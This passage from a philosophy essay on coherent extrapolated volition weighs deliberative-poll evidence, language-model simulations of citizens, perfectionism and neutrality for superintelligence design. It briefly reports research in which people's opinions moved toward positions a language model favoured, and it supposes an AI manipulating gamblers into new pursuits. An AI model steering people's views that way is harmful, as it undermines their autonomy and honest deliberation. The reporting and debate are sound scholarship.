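Some of these changes were very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21%. The two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the change was statistically significant on 19, including one on which both parties ended up on the same side. The control group hardly changed.

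People who start at 0 or 10 can only stay where they are or move inwards, so some of the movement among the most extreme participants could have occurred without any discussion. Even compared with the control group, which accounts for this, the most extreme Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer together on all 26 proposals. However, people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may be more willing than others to change their minds.

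The changes do not all favour one party. Both parties became more welcoming to refugees and more favourable to the trade agreement, but Democrats also became less supportive of several expensive programmes, partly because they worried about the national debt. A market liberal might be pleased with most of these results, while a nationalist and a socialist would each regret some of them. This pattern is weak evidence about which philosophy survives discussion, because the organisers chose the proposals from the 2019 political debate and not to test that question.

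Opinions changed much less in a South Korean poll. In 2017 a government committee asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% before they received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*).

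These figures exclude anyone who was undecided, and they could hide many individual changes of mind. If 50 people had switched to resuming and 50 others had switched to halting, the percentage would have stayed the same. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so outsiders can't check. Individual changes matter for CEV because it extrapolates each person's values before combining them.

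Fishkin and his colleagues have also held polls on the treatment of Aboriginal people in Australia and of Roma in Bulgaria. In Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics saw each other as more trustworthy after deliberating. Democrats and Republicans also felt warmer toward each other after America in One Room. On a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from about 20 to 35.

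Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to the conditions under which people met. The organisers encouraged equal status, told participants that everyone's opinion counted and gave them a shared task. These conditions are sensible for a democratic exercise, but participants also learn from them. If a village governed by elders seated them in small groups with their grandchildren, under a moderator who gave everyone an equal turn, that would already change how the village makes decisions. If the villagers then came to think less of the elders' authority, it would be difficult to tell whether the arguments or the format had changed their minds.

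The discussions seem to matter more than the reading. Earlier deliberative polls that separated the two found little or no change of opinion among people who received only information. This is somewhat at odds with Gilens's finding that bare facts change people's judgments, but a single surprising figure may change opinions more than a balanced booklet with arguments on both sides. A designer who extrapolated each person's values separately, adding only facts, could get a different result from one who also imagined people talking to each other, as Yudkowsky proposed.

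### Analytic thinking and religious belief

Psychologists have studied whether people who think more analytically are less religious. This is more relevant to whether people would keep their way of life than policy questions are, because we can learn little about that from policy questions.

In *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan (2012) reported that participants who resisted the tempting wrong answers to puzzles tended to be less religious. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In one of their experiments, students who looked at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* then reported weaker belief in God than students who looked at a picture of a discus thrower.

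Sanchez and colleagues repeated the statue experiment with a much larger sample in *Direct Replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, published in 2017, and found no evidence that the picture reduces belief. This removes some of the best evidence that analytic thinking causes disbelief. The correlation alone doesn't show causation, since a secular education, for example, might both train people to solve puzzles and make them less religious.

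The correlation between analytic thinking and religious disbelief also depends on where people live. Gervais and colleagues measured it in a range of religious and secular countries and found that it was weak overall and varied considerably between countries (*Analytic atheism: A cross-culturally weak and fickle phenomenon?*, 2018). A designer who assumed that clearer thinking leads people out of religion would therefore be relying on a pattern that hardly appears in some societies.

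These results give little support to a believer who expects faith to survive extrapolation, either. Looking at a statue for a few moments is not reflection, so its failure to change anyone's mind shows very little about the effects of years of study. A correlation between people is also a poor guide to how one person's beliefs change. A devout mathematician may be devout because she has thought about her faith for decades, and an atheist who answers puzzles quickly may never have thought about his atheism.

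### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers have recently tried to simulate deliberation with large language models. They give a model a persona, such as a retired Republican in Ohio, and ask for that person's opinion before and after a briefing or debate. If this worked, researchers could cheaply test an idealisation on thousands of simulated people.

Jang and colleagues tested six models on the Korean reactor question. For each model, they created 498 agents from real respondents' records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds. Before reading, between 29% and 89% of the agents who chose a side wanted to resume construction, depending on the model, compared with 57.0% of the real panel. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting, whereas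 the real panel had a majority for resuming. When the researchers asked without a persona, every model correctly stated that the real panel had recommended resuming, so the difference was not simply due to ignorance of the real outcome.

The debates also had less influence than they seemed to. In other experiments with invented Korean citizens, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds of debate. Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the groups ended up, on average, in nearly the same place as they had with debate. On six of seven questions, groups of GPT-6-sol agents ended with similar majorities whether they had started on one side, on the other or evenly split. The model's own tendencies are a more likely explanation for this convergence than the agents all finding the better argument,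 because agents who never heard anyone else's arguments moved to much the same place.

These tendencies change depending on whether the model is given a persona. Jang and colleagues asked whether a country should prioritize adapting to climate change or moving to renewable energy. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose adaptation 1% of the time. With full personas, it chose adaptation 97% of the time, while 70% of real respondents did. A designer therefore can't correct the simulation just by measuring the model's usual opinion and subtracting it.

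Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared five somewhat older models with the participants in America in One Room. They gave the models balanced briefings and personas based on these participants. On questions about the other party's supporters, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The personas became less hostile by 1.36 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.04 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.42 with Llama 3.3 70B. They became more hostile by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1 and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3.

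Wali and Tayyab suggest that a model follows its stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. In one test, they replaced the political briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility still fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the fall among real participants after a weekend of discussion. Few people would change that much after reading such articles. The test shows that a change after a briefing need not come from its content, though Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that behavioural evidence alone cannot reveal how the models produce the change.

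Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that their comparison is limited because the real participants had discussions and heard from experts, while the models in the main experiment only read. If information alone changes few opinions, as earlier polls suggest, DeepSeek's lack of movement may be closer to how people respond to a booklet than Wali and Tayyab's verdict of "rigidity" implies. However, DeepSeek's personas also gave almost identical answers, which real people would not.

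In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, for about ten minutes on average, while a control group talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls, and the control group showed no such association.

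This result is harder to attribute entirely to the models' leanings. Participants in the earlier polls got their arguments from briefings, experts and each other, and their opinions still moved in similar directions. But a model may have learned the same arguments the briefings contained, and the comparison would not reveal any slant they share. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes earlier research in which people moved towards the position a model favoured, even when they had started with a different one.

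The conversations with models did not reproduce all the effects of the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but not after the conversations. A ten-minute conversation with a model may change what people think about a tax without narrowing the gap between the parties. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes of opinion do not prove that the models and the polls work in the same way.

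Unequal movement is not enough to identify a model's bias either. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that simulated Republicans changed their attitudes more than simulated Democrats, and interpreted this as a sign that the model leans towards Democrats. That may be correct, but real Republicans also moved further than real Democrats on all five of the polarised immigration proposals in America in One Room, so the simulation could be reproducing a real difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how real people respond to the same question, which is what they were using the simulation to find out.

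### From a weekend to idealised reflection

The human studies give good evidence that learning and discussion can change people's views, but little evidence that views change in the same direction across cultures. Researchers would have to ask people in many countries the same questions before and after similar deliberation to find a common direction. The American and Korean polls covered different topics, and the international studies of analytic thinking compared people who already differed instead of changing how anyone thought.

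Even if people's views shift in a consistent direction over a weekend, the shift might not continue. Republicans' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell by 2.33 points in Dallas, from 7.05 to 4.72. If each further weekend had the same effect, the fourth would take support below the bottom of the scale. The shift must therefore slow at some point, and it could reverse once people had considered replies to the arguments that first impressed them. Measurements before and after one event cannot show which would happen.

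Fishkin and colleagues report that some of the changes faded in later surveys, although participants' voting intentions still differed dramatically from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". If participants forgot what they had learned, an extrapolation should probably follow the opinions they held when they left Dallas, but if they reconsidered the arguments at home and found them weaker than they had seemed, it should follow their later opinions.

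A weekend is also too short for most of the changes that would determine whether a way of life survives. Someone can change his mind about refugees between Thursday and Sunday, but he is less likely to lose a faith, discover a vocation or come to value obedience. The questionnaire did not ask about such changes. People usually make them over years, together with the family and friends who make the new life possible.

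Deliberative polls could still help to test short-term extrapolations. A designer could use the procedure to predict how a group would answer after a weekend of discussion, then hold the discussion and compare the answers. A procedure that predicted the Korean panel would vote for halting would fail. Passing would give some reason to trust a procedure's predictions about similar short discussions, but the same test could not check its prediction of what the panel would want after a thousand years.

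## Should the designers be aiming at neutrality at all?

A designer whose procedure predicted the Korean panel's vote would know what its members want after three days of discussion, but not whether South Korea ought to finish the reactors. Perfectionists think he should care more about the second kind of question. *Perfectionism*, as Patten uses the word, holds that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that the state should sometimes favour the better ones so that people lead better lives. A perfectionist designer would want a superintelligence to help people live well, and he would count it as a success if a bad way of life lost support as a result.

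Tahzib separates the claim that a state may promote the good life from the stronger claim that it must. A critic of neutral design needs only the weaker claim, because if designers may favour good ways of life, doing so is not in itself grounds for complaint.

### Raz, Sher and Arneson

Raz starts from autonomy, which liberals often cite as the reason for neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* he imagines a man trapped in a pit for life. The man has enough food and, once he gets used to it, no pain, but he can choose little except whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. He makes choices all day and is still not autonomous, so autonomy must require an adequate range of options. Raz thinks these have to be good options, because choosing something worthless freely does not make it worthwhile. He concludes that autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue the good.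 Many good options also need public support, since nobody can marry in a society without the institution of marriage. A state that aims to promote autonomy should therefore maintain valuable practices and may let worthless ones disappear. Raz mostly favours doing this through subsidies and public honours, because coercion reduces autonomy.

Patten answers that a large liberal society already contains thousands of options, and that Raz came close to conceding this in a later essay. Raz wrote there that almost all societies have an adequate range of options, but that many deny some groups, such as foreigners and the poor, access to it. A state can remove these barriers without ranking the options.

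This reply depends on contingent facts about modern societies. A superintelligence that did all the useful work might remove most careers within a few years. Raz's argument would then give its designers a reason to preserve or invent worthwhile occupations, and they would need some view about which occupations are worthwhile. That view could be modest, since it would only have to distinguish a surgeon's life from life in the pit.

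In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), Sher argues that a government has as much right to promote the good as a private person has. Nobody objects when a woman who thinks opera is better than gambling leaves her money to an opera house, so he thinks a government may act on the same judgment. Patten replies that the government makes other people pay. Suppose it taxes betting shops to fund choirs, and 30 of every 100 gamblers take up singing. Those 30 may be better off, but the other 70 pay more for a pastime that, on the perfectionist's own view, already gave them a poor life, and some of their betting shops close. Sher is more hopeful about how many people such incentives would change, but Patten thinks it would take "a small miracle" to change everyone, and that the policy is unfair to those who don't change.

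A superintelligence might perform that miracle. If it knew exactly what would draw each gambler to a choir, no gamblers would be left to treat unfairly. It might also pay for the choirs without taxing anyone. Arneson has put a similar case to neutralists, in which a state spends a windfall on opera at no cost to taxpayers. Patten replies that the subsidy could still draw audiences away from musicals, so people who still love musicals would pay more for worse shows. But he accepts that a small unfairness can be worth tolerating if it saves opera from vanishing.

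His fairness objection is therefore much weaker against an AI that is both rich and persuasive. A different objection becomes stronger, because an AI that can convert 100 out of 100 gamblers is no longer offering them an opportunity. Raz would have to agree, since he thinks autonomy requires freedom from manipulation as well as good options.

In *Description of Research*, Arneson says he has always resisted the idea that a society could be just whether or not its members lead genuinely good lives. An AI could give people fair shares of resources and complete freedom, and they could all still spend their lives on something trivial. Patten could find no injustice in this, but Arneson would not call the society just.

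Arneson's best-known attack on neutrality is *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003). He describes neutralists as wanting to extend religious tolerance to every dispute about how to live. He and other critics ask why disagreement should disqualify judgments about the good life but not judgments about justice. Every state acts on views about taxes and punishment that people dispute as stubbornly as they dispute religion. Jonathan Quong replied in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that liberal citizens who disagree about justice usually share some premises, such as the freedom and equality of citizens, whereas people who disagree about the good life may share none. This is a fair reply on behalf of a liberal state, but it is less useful to the designers of CEV because their extrapolation base includes many people who reject the liberal premises.

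*The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2004) gives neutrality a smaller role. It concedes that neutrality is unsustainable as a very abstract principle. But a government can also go wrong by deciding a question it would do better to leave alone, and the classic example is which religion is true. On this view, designers would have to show for each subject that the AI does better to abstain. They could probably show this for religion, but it would be harder for addictive entertainment, where doing nothing might leave millions of people in lives they are ashamed of.

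### Why prefer idealised wishes to actual ones?

CEV's designers want to help people without saying what a good life is, but they still have to explain why the AI should follow improved wishes instead of the ones people have. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raised this problem for subjectivists, who think things are good for a person because she wants them.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. Many subjectivists would ask what she would want if she were better informed.

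Enoch compares improving a person's wishes to looking after a watch. You change the battery because you want the watch to show the right time, and the right time does not depend on your watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Likewise, improving a person's wishes makes sense if they are a means of finding out what is good for her, but it is hard to see what the improvement is for if her wishes are what make things good for her.

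The designers of CEV face the same dilemma. If idealised wishes matter because they track what is valuable, the designers already believe in a standard of value independent of anyone's wishes, and a perfectionist will tell them to aim at it directly. If idealised wishes do not track value, the designers need some other reason to prefer them to people's current wishes.

Designers who choose tracking can answer the perfectionist that we can trust a method without knowing what answer it will give. Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tasters clear their palates between samples, arrive equally hungry and try the flavours in varying orders. The organisers can run the test blind and need no opinion about which flavour ought to win. Designers could similarly remove known sources of error, such as false beliefs, without a list of what is good.

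It is also unclear what aiming directly at value would involve. On Arbital, Yudkowsky points out that nobody can tell an AI to compute what is right without giving it "an actual computable question", because "right" is only a word. A perfectionist would have to write down either the answer, which may be wrong, or a way of finding it, in which case he would be designing a rival method.

So the perfectionist cannot claim that tracking makes extrapolation pointless. But if wishes are instruments for detecting value, designers should give more weight to the people whose wishes detect it best, much as someone with one good watch and nine bad ones would rely on the good one. CEV gives everyone an equal share, and that would then need a separate defence.

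Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to include everyone, but only under certain conditions. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so including everyone is better than picking one person at random. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Nobody knows whether people are more or less than 50% likely to be right about how to live. The extrapolated people's answers would not be independent either, because in CEV they grow up together. A designer who wants the procedure to track the right answer therefore cannot assume that extrapolating everyone is the most accurate method, and would do better to defend equal shares as fair.

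On Arbital, Yudkowsky identifies what is right with what a person would want after extrapolation, so he does not rely on those wishes tracking a separate standard. In his view, the person's mind at the time she asks fixes what is right, so murder would not become right if everyone later came to want it. He applies this idea to explain why CEV leaves animals out of the extrapolation base. If people ought to care about all mammals, he says, their extrapolated selves will decide to, and if those selves do not, it "wasn't right".

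Sobel nonetheless gives subjectivists a reason to prefer informed wishes, without relying on a prior standard of value. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the happy marriage she falsely imagines, which isn't available. If she knew what the marriage would really be like, any wish that remained would be for the actual marriage. Sobel concludes that informed wishes are more genuinely for their objects. He also thinks it unlikely that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

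This is a good reply to Enoch, but it explains only the "knew more" clause of CEV. It does not explain why the procedure should use the people we wished we were, or give people more self-control. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and this would change his mind. He may already have known exactly what a world without green shoes would be like. The printout corrects his picture of himself, so the designer needs some other reason to prefer the wish he has after reading it.

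Sobel's reply also fits experiences better than commitments. If you know what an ice cream tastes like, you know nearly everything relevant to whether you want it. But a man who has promised his dying father to keep the farm may already know exactly how dull the farm will be, and learning more about that would not make his wish to keep it any more genuine. Sobel also admits that idealisation loses this rationale wherever it cannot supply an accurate forecast, and his 1994 argument suggests that it often cannot.

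Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but the matter remains unsettled. Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, still has to explain to his critics why idealised desires are better than actual ones. Enoch allowed from the start that his argument does not defeat philosophers who admit they are revising the ordinary idea of value rather than describing it.

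Designers can use a similar exception, because they are choosing a policy and do not need a theory of what makes things good. They could prefer informed wishes simply because people regret acting on mistakes. Enoch's dilemma does not refute this defence, but it does mean that designers cannot treat the extra authority of idealised wishes as obvious.

### The wishes people have now

Liberal neutralists have their own objection to idealisation. Patten bases neutrality on self-determination, which concerns the conception of the good a person actually holds, whether or not it is valuable. CEV replaces people's actual conceptions with the ones they would hold under better conditions, so it may fail the people liberal neutrality is supposed to protect.

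Yudkowsky accepts part of this point. In an Arbital discussion of how to help someone with confused pizza preferences, he says it would be unhelpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni, even if the vegetarian would enjoy its taste most. The vegetarian's convictions count for more than his pleasure. But if the vegetarian would give up vegetarianism after considering every argument about animals, CEV would count him as someone who eats meat. On Patten's view, the state owes him a fair opportunity to live as a vegetarian today, whatever he might conclude after hearing more arguments.

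Patten gives reasons for caring about the conception a person has now. Valuable activities do not usually improve someone's life unless they fit what she herself thinks worthwhile, so a Catholic gains little from an excellent secular life that she regards as empty. Some commitments also matter more than others. People feel they cannot give up certain duties of religion, family or friendship without betraying someone. A state that refuses to accommodate such a commitment can suggest that the person is less than a full member of society.

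Kymlicka, although he is a liberal, would not be satisfied with actual conceptions alone. He thinks that people want to lead a life that is really good, and know that their present beliefs about it could be false. The vegetarian wants to live by his opinion of animals, but he also wants that opinion to be correct. If so, an AI that protected his present views against all argument would be ignoring something he cares about.

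However, Kymlicka adds that a life goes better only if the person leads it from the inside, according to his own beliefs about what is valuable. He therefore wants people to be free to question their beliefs and live by their conclusions. Extrapolation works out a conclusion before the person has reached it. An AI that changes the vegetarian's mind by giving him the arguments satisfies both of Kymlicka's conditions, while one that merely predicts he would change his mind and takes away his vegetables satisfies neither. This is close to the problem Carlsmith calls passivity, one of his worries, along with circularity and indeterminacy, about letting an idealised self decide what to value.

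A defender of CEV can reply that well-informed people would probably want everyone to be free to live by their actual convictions, so the AI would protect the vegetarian after all. This may well be true, but his protection would then depend on what the rest of extrapolated humanity wants, and Patten thinks the vegetarian already has a claim to it.

A more cautious design would correct only people's beliefs about means. Sobel describes a theory like this by Donald Hubin, which gives authority to what people actually want for its own sake and uses information only to find out how to get it. The vegetarian would keep his concern for animals, and the AI would tell him which cheeses contain rennet from calves. Enoch thinks Hubin also has to explain why only some desires count. For Hubin this is a problem in the theory of value, but a designer who wants to respect self-determination can easily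 answer that the desires Hubin counts are the aims people are trying to live by.

The drawback is that such an AI would leave bad aims unchanged. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. If he wants revenge for its own sake, Hubin's version would only help him take it efficiently. Patten would not protect his aim, since it denies the Capulets self-determination. But a designer who follows Patten would need a theory of justice to stop him, because neither his wishes nor his interest in self-determination would.

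### Is neutrality a liberal ideal?

The argument so far has assumed that neutrality treats ways of life fairly, which perfectionists often deny. People in Rawls's original position don't know their own aims, so they try to secure things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities and money. Part of Nagel's 1973 objection to Rawls was that these things are not equally useful for every plan. They help someone who wants to go his own way more than someone who can live well only in a particular kind of society, such as one whose members work together to suppress their baser desires.

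Kymlicka answers that people who receive individual shares can still pool them and live communally. Monks who renounce private property still need land and a roof, and if each of them starts with a fair share, they can buy a monastery together. Liberals also don't expect anyone to judge ways of life alone. Kymlicka wants to keep the state out of these judgments so that people can make them together in families, churches and clubs.

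This answer works for the monks but not for a way of life that needs everybody's participation, since its followers would have to use other people's shares. CEV also weakens the second part of the answer. Churches and families can discuss the good life outside the state, but an AI that extrapolates volitions has to predict where those discussions would lead and act on its prediction. No forum would be beyond its reach, unless the extrapolation showed that people would want it to wait for the real discussions.

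Alasdair MacIntyre makes a more historical criticism in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He argues that liberalism began by rejecting tradition in favour of principles that any rational person could accept. Liberals never agreed on the principles, and their continuing argument about them became another tradition, with its own conception of the good. Within this tradition, claims about the good enter public debate only as preferences, which the state weighs against other preferences. If a Catholic argues that usury corrupts a whole society, for example, his claim counts only as a preference against usury.

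CEV treats the Catholic in much the same way. He believes that people would reject usury on reflection because it is wrong, not the other way round. The procedure can use his belief only as evidence of what he wants, and it would ban usury only if enough other people wanted the same. This is a bias in the form of the procedure, and it would remain even if CEV banned usury.

Patten can reply to MacIntyre, as he can to Nagel, that downstream neutrality was never supposed to have neutral foundations. Fair opportunity for self-determination can be a sound value even though it has a history. The designers of CEV could likewise defend fairness between people as correct while admitting that it is a moral view. They would then have to stop suggesting that people of every morality would recommend their procedure, since MacIntyre's Catholic has principled reasons to refuse it.

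This criticism gives perfectionists only limited support, because if every standard belongs to a tradition, so does their list of good lives. MacIntyre agrees with liberals that the modern state should not impose a conception of the good, but his reason is that the state is never neutral and nobody should trust it to do so.

### Error and oppression

This kind of distrust is probably the best reason for the designers of a powerful AI not to be perfectionists. Patten notes that a state is likely to misjudge which ways of life are valuable. A state that subsidises the wrong art can cut the subsidy the next year, but a superintelligence might pursue the wrong ideal for as long as people exist.

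CEV's advocates use this argument against programming the AI with liberal democratic values. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, such as glorious death in battle, everyone born since would have been bound by them. But even the Greeks could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and so told the AI to work out what they would want if they learned more and considered more arguments. Yudkowsky recommends that we do the same, in case we are no wiser than they were.

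Yudkowsky agrees that liberal democratic values are good, but says that apple pie is good too. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves includes life, health, pleasure, happiness and 25 other items, and Yudkowsky is certain it is incomplete. He also asks whether someone who wants to program liberal democratic values might want to adjust their definition a little after further discussion. If they probably would, it seems rash to fix the present wording for a million years.

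This is a strong argument against a fixed list. It is weaker against perfectionists in general, because a perfectionist could tell the AI to investigate what is good and stay open to correction. The example also persuades us partly because we already think the Greeks were wrong about battle. It does not show that extrapolation would have corrected them. Greeks who admired courage above everything might have idealised themselves differently, by asking what they would want if they were braver. Their mistake would then have been in the procedure instead of the list. Yudkowsky can reply that CEV lets people rewrite the procedure later, but the Greek version would let only very brave people rewrite it.

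The Greeks would also have found it hard to check their work. Yudkowsky imagines them looking at the predicted result before they run the AI, and being horrified to see so few glorious deaths. If they override the result, they might as well have programmed their own values. If they refuse on principle to look and the AI has an undetected fault, it may turn their world into paperclips.

Oppression is a separate danger, because a state could oppress people in the name of a good it had correctly identified. Sher rejects the idea that neutrality protects citizens from this. He argues that legal rights give enough protection, and that the United States has such rights even though it funds the arts and regulates obscenity for perfectionist reasons. Simon Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, replies that those rights may be a neutral core, with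 perfectionism permitted only outside it. For example, a country can display a nativity scene in the town square and still be neutral about who may hold office.

Sher's argument is also less reassuring when applied to a superintelligence. Legal rights protect people because courts, police forces and voters can resist a government that violates them. If one AI controlled everything, whether it respected rights would depend entirely on its goal.

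Clarke offers a wager. Nobody yet knows the truth about religion, sexuality or the importance of choosing for oneself. God might require a certain kind of worship, and a life without it might be badly impaired, in which case a perfectionist state could have reason to force people to attend services. Or the truth might be harmless. Clarke thinks we should choose neutrality because perfectionist policies risk terrible oppression for modest gains. He calls this a reversal of Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God because the possible loss from not believing is so large.

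Let *p* be the probability that the truth about the good would call for oppression, *H* the harm if a perfectionist state then acted on it, and *G* the benefit of perfectionist policies if the truth is harmless. If a neutral state avoids the harm and forgoes the benefit, neutrality has the higher expected value when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*G*. With invented values of *H* = 100 and *G* = 1, *p* need only exceed about 1%. But a superintelligence that knew how to make every life excellent might provide a much larger benefit than a state that funds libraries. If *G* is 50 and *H* is still 100, neutrality is better only when *p* exceeds one third.

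The wager also works only if oppression counts as a harm even when the truth about the good calls for it. Someone who thinks that forced worship would save souls will expect the terrible loss to come from not forcing it, much as Pascal expected it to come from not believing. Clarke's argument is therefore addressed to people who already want to avoid oppression more than they want to enforce the good. They include most liberals and many believers, but not everyone in CEV's extrapolation base.

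CEV gives only partial protection even to people who accept the wager, because it keeps the designers, but not extrapolated humanity, from imposing their ideals. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if 90% of people would, on any reasonable extrapolation, be content to own artificial people as slaves. If the contributors' extrapolated volition vetoed this result, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would act unilaterally and without concern for others if they had unchecked power. He thinks the people with parts left out would have no good objection, since someone who approves of acting unilaterally cannot complain when others do it to them.

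The exclusion rests on a judgment about how people may treat one another, not a ranking of ways of life, so a liberal neutralist can accept it. But Yudkowsky designed it to remove selfish people, and those who oppress others for the sake of the good are often not selfish. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls cares deeply about their welfare, so the exclusion might not remove him.

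## Which kind of neutrality can each extrapolation scheme achieve?

The inquisitor is dangerous because CEV combines everyone's wishes into one output that governs everyone. An AI that extrapolated each person's wishes separately, and applied the result only to that person's life, would give him no power over heretics. Other schemes would restrain him by requiring wide agreement, making him bargain, or extrapolating people only a short way beyond what they already accept. A designer can justify any of these schemes without ranking ways of life. The schemes differ more in how equally they treat ways of life and how much they change them.

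### Three ways to treat ways of life equally

Patten describes three strategies a state can use to accommodate rival ways of life equally. Under *privatisation*, the state makes general rules and otherwise neither helps nor hinders particular pursuits. His examples are the basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and a market in which people buy what they like. An AI using this strategy would stop people attacking one another and leave decisions about work, worship and family to them.

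*Generic entanglement* means supplying things that nearly every way of life uses. A city that sends fire engines to a burning synagogue helps Jews worship, but it would also send them to a burning church or casino. An AI could deflect asteroids on the same grounds. Patten admits that schools and health care are less pure examples, and much of what a superintelligence could offer would be like these. Nearly everyone could use a cure for cancer, but a cure for ageing would disrupt a village where the young wait to inherit their elders' land.

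*Evenhandedness* means supporting each way of life in its own way. A council that builds a skateboard park also tries to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts. A superintelligence could provide far more than a council, but its designers would have to decide what counts as equal support. Suppose the invented society of 50 traditionalists, 30 individualists and 20 people devoted to communal duty has 300 units to spend. If each way of life gets 100 units, the traditionalists receive 2 each and the communal group 5 each. The traditionalists can object that they get less than half as much per person because their way of life is popular. If each person gets 3 units instead, the traditionalists receive 150 in total and the communal group only 60. The communal group can object that a meeting hall costs much the same for 20 members as for 50.

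Patten considers privatisation the purest strategy but says a state will sometimes have good reason to choose one of the others. He allows that neutral intentions or neutral effects might help the state decide. All three strategies work best where people can live differently side by side. A town can have both a skateboard park and a swimming pool, but its streets can't be both busy and silent on the Sabbath.

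### Extrapolating each person separately

An individual scheme is a form of privatisation. The AI works out what each person would want and applies the answer within that person's own sphere. The justification is that nobody has authority over anyone else's life. That justification doesn't rank ways of life, and it should satisfy the libertarian.

The scheme does not protect existing ways of life from change. If a woman would stop keeping the Sabbath once she knew more, the AI would arrange her life without it, and her congregation would lose a member without having been outvoted. The scheme also works better for people who can live apart than for people whose way of life needs the whole village to take part.

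Yudkowsky thinks individual extrapolation could make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. Even this scheme needs rules about who counts as an individual and where each person's sphere ends, such as whether chimpanzees get their own spheres and whether a man's loud music belongs to his sphere or his neighbour's. If each extrapolated person controls only his own sphere, nobody can change these rules, so the programmers would have to get them right the first time. This is why he calls the step from a collective procedure to an individual one a "one-way hatch".

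A designer could try to avoid this by adding an amendment clause that changes the rules if every extrapolated person wants them changed. This would coerce nobody, but one holdout among billions could block any correction. If the clause required less than unanimity, some people could change the rules for others, which is what the libertarian wanted to prevent. So Yudkowsky is right that a purely individual scheme cannot correct its own foundations. But a collective scheme leads to individual freedom only if enough people choose to give up their control over others, and those who benefit from that control may not give it up. His argument shows that starting collectively keeps the libertarian's preferred outcome possible, but not that it makes that outcome likely.

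People can also harm others within their private spheres. Yudkowsky imagines a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. He suggests that a selfish majority might vote for this rule because they would lose nothing by it. An individual scheme could produce the same result without a vote, unless its rules counted the created beings as individuals too.

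### One output for everyone

Collective CEV counts each person equally, but it does not guarantee equal treatment for ways of life. Extrapolated humanity could choose privatisation, fund everybody's institutions evenhandedly, or give everything to the largest group. The designers would have treated people equally in all three cases.

Minorities bear the risk. When critics object to the tyranny of the majority, Yudkowsky asks whether they are sure they don't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority". He is thinking of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. Their wishes, extrapolated separately, might not include being rescued, so the majority's idea of rescue could be their only protection. An adult dissenter has less reason to welcome the majority's idea of rescue. Yudkowsky accepts that he might turn out to be in the 5% himself, as a pure libertarian who had thrown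 away his one chance to free humanity, and says this would be better than being dead. Members of a sect who would rather die than break its law could not take the same comfort.

He guesses that the procedure's successor will protect minorities with a built-in bill of rights, perhaps one that binds humanity forever even if people change their minds. He will not write one into the initial dynamic because, if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Without rights in the initial dynamic to protect it from the extrapolated majority, a minority would have only the rights that the extrapolated population granted in the successor.

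### Acting only above a level of agreement

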